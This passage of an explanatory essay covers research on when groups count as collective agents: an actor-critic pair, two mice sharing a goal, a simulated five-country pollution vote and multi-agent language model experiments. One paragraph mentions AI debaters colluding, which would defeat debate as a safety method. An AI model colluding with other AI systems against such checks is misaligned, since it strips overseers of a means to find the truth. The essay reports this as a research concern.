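The equation has to hold only for a chosen set of interventions. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a campaign can show two advertisements to 99 voters, who fall into three groups of 33. The simple model records only each group's total vote and who wins. It correctly predicts the effect of showing either advertisement, but Beckers and Halpern have to exclude interventions that change one person's vote, because it isn't clear what such a change corresponds to in the simple model.

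Jørgensen and colleagues extend this test to causal games, where an intervention can also change an agent's policy or the probabilities it faces. Since a game can have several equilibria, the detailed and simple models must agree on all of them.

### An actor and a critic

In the actor-critic design described earlier, the critic's goal is to estimate reward accurately and the actor's goal is to get a high estimate, so neither has the goal of maximising reward itself. Kenton and colleagues suggested, but didn't prove, that one could also describe the pair as a single agent that maximises reward. Jørgensen and colleagues proved this for a system that chooses once between two actions.

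Suppose going left earns a reward 10% of the time and going right 60% of the time. An accurate critic gives the actor estimates of 0.1 and 0.6, so the actor goes right. If we swap the effects of the two actions, the critic swaps its estimates and the actor goes left. A single agent that always picked the action with the higher expected reward would make the same choices, whatever the probabilities. The simple model can therefore leave out the critic.

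The proof assumes that the critic is right about both actions, but the critic's utility doesn't guarantee this because it depends only on the estimate for the action the actor takes. If the critic reports 0.1 for left and 0 for right, the actor always goes left, and the estimate for left is correct. Neither the actor nor the critic gains by changing alone, yet the pair misses most of the available reward. As with the offer of 2 coins that nobody made, the error is about an action that nobody takes.

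A critic that anticipated the actor's response might even give right a low estimate to steer the actor left, where the reward is easier to predict. The critic's average squared error is at best 0.09 for left and 0.24 for right. The one-agent model works only if the critic doesn't steer the actor this way, for example because it treats the actor's policy as fixed. The model therefore relies on the critic itself assuming policy independence.

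### Two agents with the same goal

In another example from the paper, two agents have the same utility function but still don't form a collective agent. In terms of mice, suppose both get 2 pieces of cheese if they both go right, 1 piece if they both go left, and nothing if they split up. A single agent controlling both mice would send them right. But if both mice always go left, neither can do better by changing only its own policy. The detailed model therefore has two equilibria without randomisation, while the one-agent model has only one, so the mice fail the test.

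The two mice qualify as a collective agent if each chooses as though the other will adapt to its choice, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality. Going right is then clearly better, so both go right. The mice qualify by giving up policy independence, whereas the actor and critic qualified only if the critic kept it.

Kenton and colleagues found a problem when they applied their procedure for discovering agents to a game in which a robot helps a human, shares the human's utility, and has to learn what the human wants by watching. The procedure attributed all the decisions to a single agent, which they regard as an error. The example of the two mice also supports their view, since agents that share a utility function can still get stuck where a single agent wouldn't.

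### Members that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out collective agency in some groups. To set aside constant utility functions, they define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. They then show that a group isn't a non-trivial agent if

- the simple model is a valid abstraction, and every intervention in it corresponds to at least one in the detailed model,
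- the summary of what the group observes never merges situations that the detailed model distinguishes, and
- no member's policy ever responds to a change in anything else.

The proof compares any two settings of the surroundings. The members have the same policies in both, so they respond to each observation with the same probabilities. The summary keeps all their observations distinct, so the group's policy is also the same in both.

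The condition about observations matters because a coarse summary of them can make a fixed policy seem to adapt. Suppose a mouse always goes left when it sees a red light and right when it sees a blue one. An observer who records only that a light came on will see the mouse go left 90% of the time when 90% of the lights are red, and 10% of the time when 10% are red. To this observer, the mouse seems to have changed its policy, although only the proportion of red lights is different.

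For measures such as MEG, the result means that treating the other agents' policies as fixed also rules out those agents forming a non-trivial collective agent. If the mice around mouse a are working as a team, an observer who gives each of them a fixed table of probabilities can reproduce their past behaviour but can't represent how the team would respond to a change. Showing that the other agents don't form a collective agent isn't enough to justify treating their policies as fixed, because the two mice that share a goal adapt to each other and still fail the test.

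A language model whose weights no longer change has a fixed policy if we count everything it reads as an observation. If we leave out the earlier messages in a conversation, the model can seem to change its policy from one conversation to the next, like the mouse with the coloured lights.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could eventually help with safety methods that depend on AI systems not colluding. In debate, for example, two systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth, and the method may fail if they collude. The present result wouldn't apply to debaters that adapt their policies to each other.

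### Five countries and three voting rules

The paper's largest example tests whether a country can be treated as one agent when its citizens vote. Five simulated countries have 1,000 citizens between them, from 99 in the smallest to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and a citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²,

where q is the pollution from the citizen's own country, Q is the total from all five, and a, b and d vary from person to person. Citizens therefore benefit from some pollution at home but suffer from the world total. The interventions reduce each citizen's a by a different amount, as a tax or a campaign might.

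In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens are players and the votes lead to a Nash equilibrium. The simple model has only five players, the countries, whose utility functions have the same form with parameters A, B and D. In equilibrium, each country's pollution is

q = A / (2B) − (D / B) × Q.

Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network to translate the 1,000 individual changes into a value of A/B for each country. They estimated D/B separately and assumed that the interventions didn't affect it. They used 1,000 sets of interventions for training and 500 others for testing. The baseline always predicts the level of pollution without any intervention.

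| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

(These are mean absolute errors, added up over the five countries. For comparison, with average preferences and no intervention, total pollution would be about 8.3.)

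Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their utility functions, the country chooses the level of pollution that maximises the total, and payments make honesty the best choice for everyone. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each one, so each country is exactly one agent by construction. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the neural network. Jørgensen and colleagues call this rule unrealistic and use it as a simple baseline.

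Under the median rule, each citizen votes for a pollution level and the country adopts the middle one. If the same citizen were always in the middle, the country would behave exactly like that citizen. The interventions can put someone else in the middle, but in a country with a hundred or more citizens, those near the middle want similar levels. This probably explains why treating the country as one agent still works well.

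The random dictator rule picks one citizen from each country and follows that person's preferences. After each draw, every country behaves exactly like one agent, the dictator, but the next draw may pick a very different dictator. The network must make its prediction without knowing who will be chosen. The baseline error of 4.645 is more than half of average total pollution, so the draw matters far more than the interventions. The network could still have done slightly better than the baseline by predicting how the interventions changed the average, but it did slightly worse, perhaps because it fitted random variation in the training data.

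This rule also does badly because the test allows only one predicted level per country. A forecast that gave the correct probability of every level would get no credit for those probabilities, but it would do well under a log score like MEG's. The result shows that no single utility function predicts each outcome, but the countries' behaviour could follow a predictable distribution.

The good results are less impressive than they look because the baseline doesn't take the interventions into account. A neural network that predicted pollution directly might have done as well as the one that treated the countries as agents. As with Dennett's lectern, the useful comparison is with the best prediction we could make without assuming a goal.

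The simulation also favours the simple model by giving countries and citizens utility functions of the same form. Citizens' preferences come from the same ranges in every country, apart from scaling for population, and nobody forms a party or learns from earlier votes. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realism. Their models describe equilibria and can't represent agents whose policies keep changing as they learn.

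### Simulating a group without assuming its goals

Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of many agents, without first deciding what goals any of them has. They compare this to training pilots in a flight simulator. Researchers would put AI agents in a realistic environment, vary the constraints, and observe whether the agents' behaviour persists, follows norms or changes the environment. The agents influence each other in the simulation, so researchers can run it without either independence assumption.

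Their example is *Cooperate or Collapse*, by Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in which language model agents share a limited resource and can negotiate over its use. With the models of the time, even the best groups kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was key to success.

A simulation can also reveal behaviour that simple tests of one agent miss. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of a language model in a naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, and gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents had a record of their last five games but weren't told that they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about round 15.

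Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when agents with no memories showed no preference between them. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues studied games with only two letters. In one case, an agent had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M. It chose M next 85% of the time. With the two letters swapped in its memory, it chose Q only 45% of the time. The bias was therefore already part of each agent's policy, but it appeared only after an agent had failed to match its partners.

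*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that we can't reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents alone. That is true if we test the agents only with empty memories. An observer could instead give one agent each possible memory in turn and record its choices. This is feasible with two letters, where there are 1,024 possible memories of five games, but with ten letters there are ten billion, so it's much easier to run the simulation.

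Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the letter the group had rejected. The rest of the group switched to that letter only when there were enough of these agents. A single agent that controlled the rest of the group and wanted as many matches as possible would have switched regardless of their number, because the added agents would never change. This intervention shows that the group isn't a single agent with that goal, although it looks like one when left alone. Researchers can therefore use a simulation to test for collective agency, but only after proposing a goal for the group.

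*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a test of whether a group is more than a collection of individuals. The test doesn't require specifying a group utility function. It looks for information that agents provide together but not separately. For example, if two mice each choose a pile by flipping a coin, knowing where one went doesn't help us predict whether they split up, but we can tell if we know where both went.

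*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a task Riedl used. Ten agents each propose a whole number, trying to make the total match a hidden target, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Groups without special instructions showed strong joint structure over time but little coordination. When Riedl gave the agents different personas and told them to think about what the others might do, they began to complement each other in pursuing the target. Joint structure alone therefore doesn't show that a group is pursuing a goal.

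Rajcic and Søgaard raise an objection to their own proposal. The population they want to simulate keeps changing, so researchers would have to predict how people will use AI agents in future to keep a simulation relevant. The naming game shows part of the problem, because all four models settled on shared letters but favoured different ones. An observer couldn't have used one model to predict which letter another would choose. Rajcic and Søgaard also warn that a simulation is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real situation.

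Lee and colleagues argue that most social simulations give agents little scope to pursue conflicting objectives of their own, while economic simulations allow this in small, restricted settings. Researchers who add such objectives have to decide what the agents should want, even if they don't use those goals to explain what happens.

### From the group back to one member

A group can score highly for a goal even when none of its members does. If we treat the two mice that follow the mediator's coin as one agent choosing among four joint moves, its MEG for eating as much as possible is 0.69 nats. Each mouse scores 0 when we measure it separately and leave the coin out of the model.

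Rational members can also make an aimless group. When both mice take the larger pile with probability 5/7, each is playing its best response, but together they eat 5.14 pieces on average. Two mice choosing at random would eat 5.25. The pair's MEG for total food is almost 0, and slightly negative with the sign correction. (These scores are calculated here.)

An observer can't infer a member's goal from the group's. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, lowering one citizen's a by 0.1 has the same effect on the country as lowering it by 0.01 for each of ten citizens. Under the median rule, a citizen's preferences can change a great deal without affecting the result, as long as they stay on the same side of the median. The detailed model predicts how a change in one citizen affects the country, but many different sets of citizens would produce the same country.

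*Explaining collective agency*, a philosophy paper, argues against treating an organised group as a black box and ignoring what its members believe and intend. The random dictator rule is a simple case that supports this argument, because an observer who knows each dictator's preferences can predict every country's pollution exactly, while one who looks only at the countries can't.

A simulation makes it easier to study one member of a group, because researchers can replace that member and rerun the simulation. They can then measure how much the member affects the group, but not what it wants. In the naming game, the instructions explained how players scored points and asked the model to predict what a player would do next. A model that repeated a successful letter might have been trying to score points, or just predicting that a player would repeat it. To tell which, researchers would have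 to state both hypotheses and find a change to the game that would lead to different choices under each.
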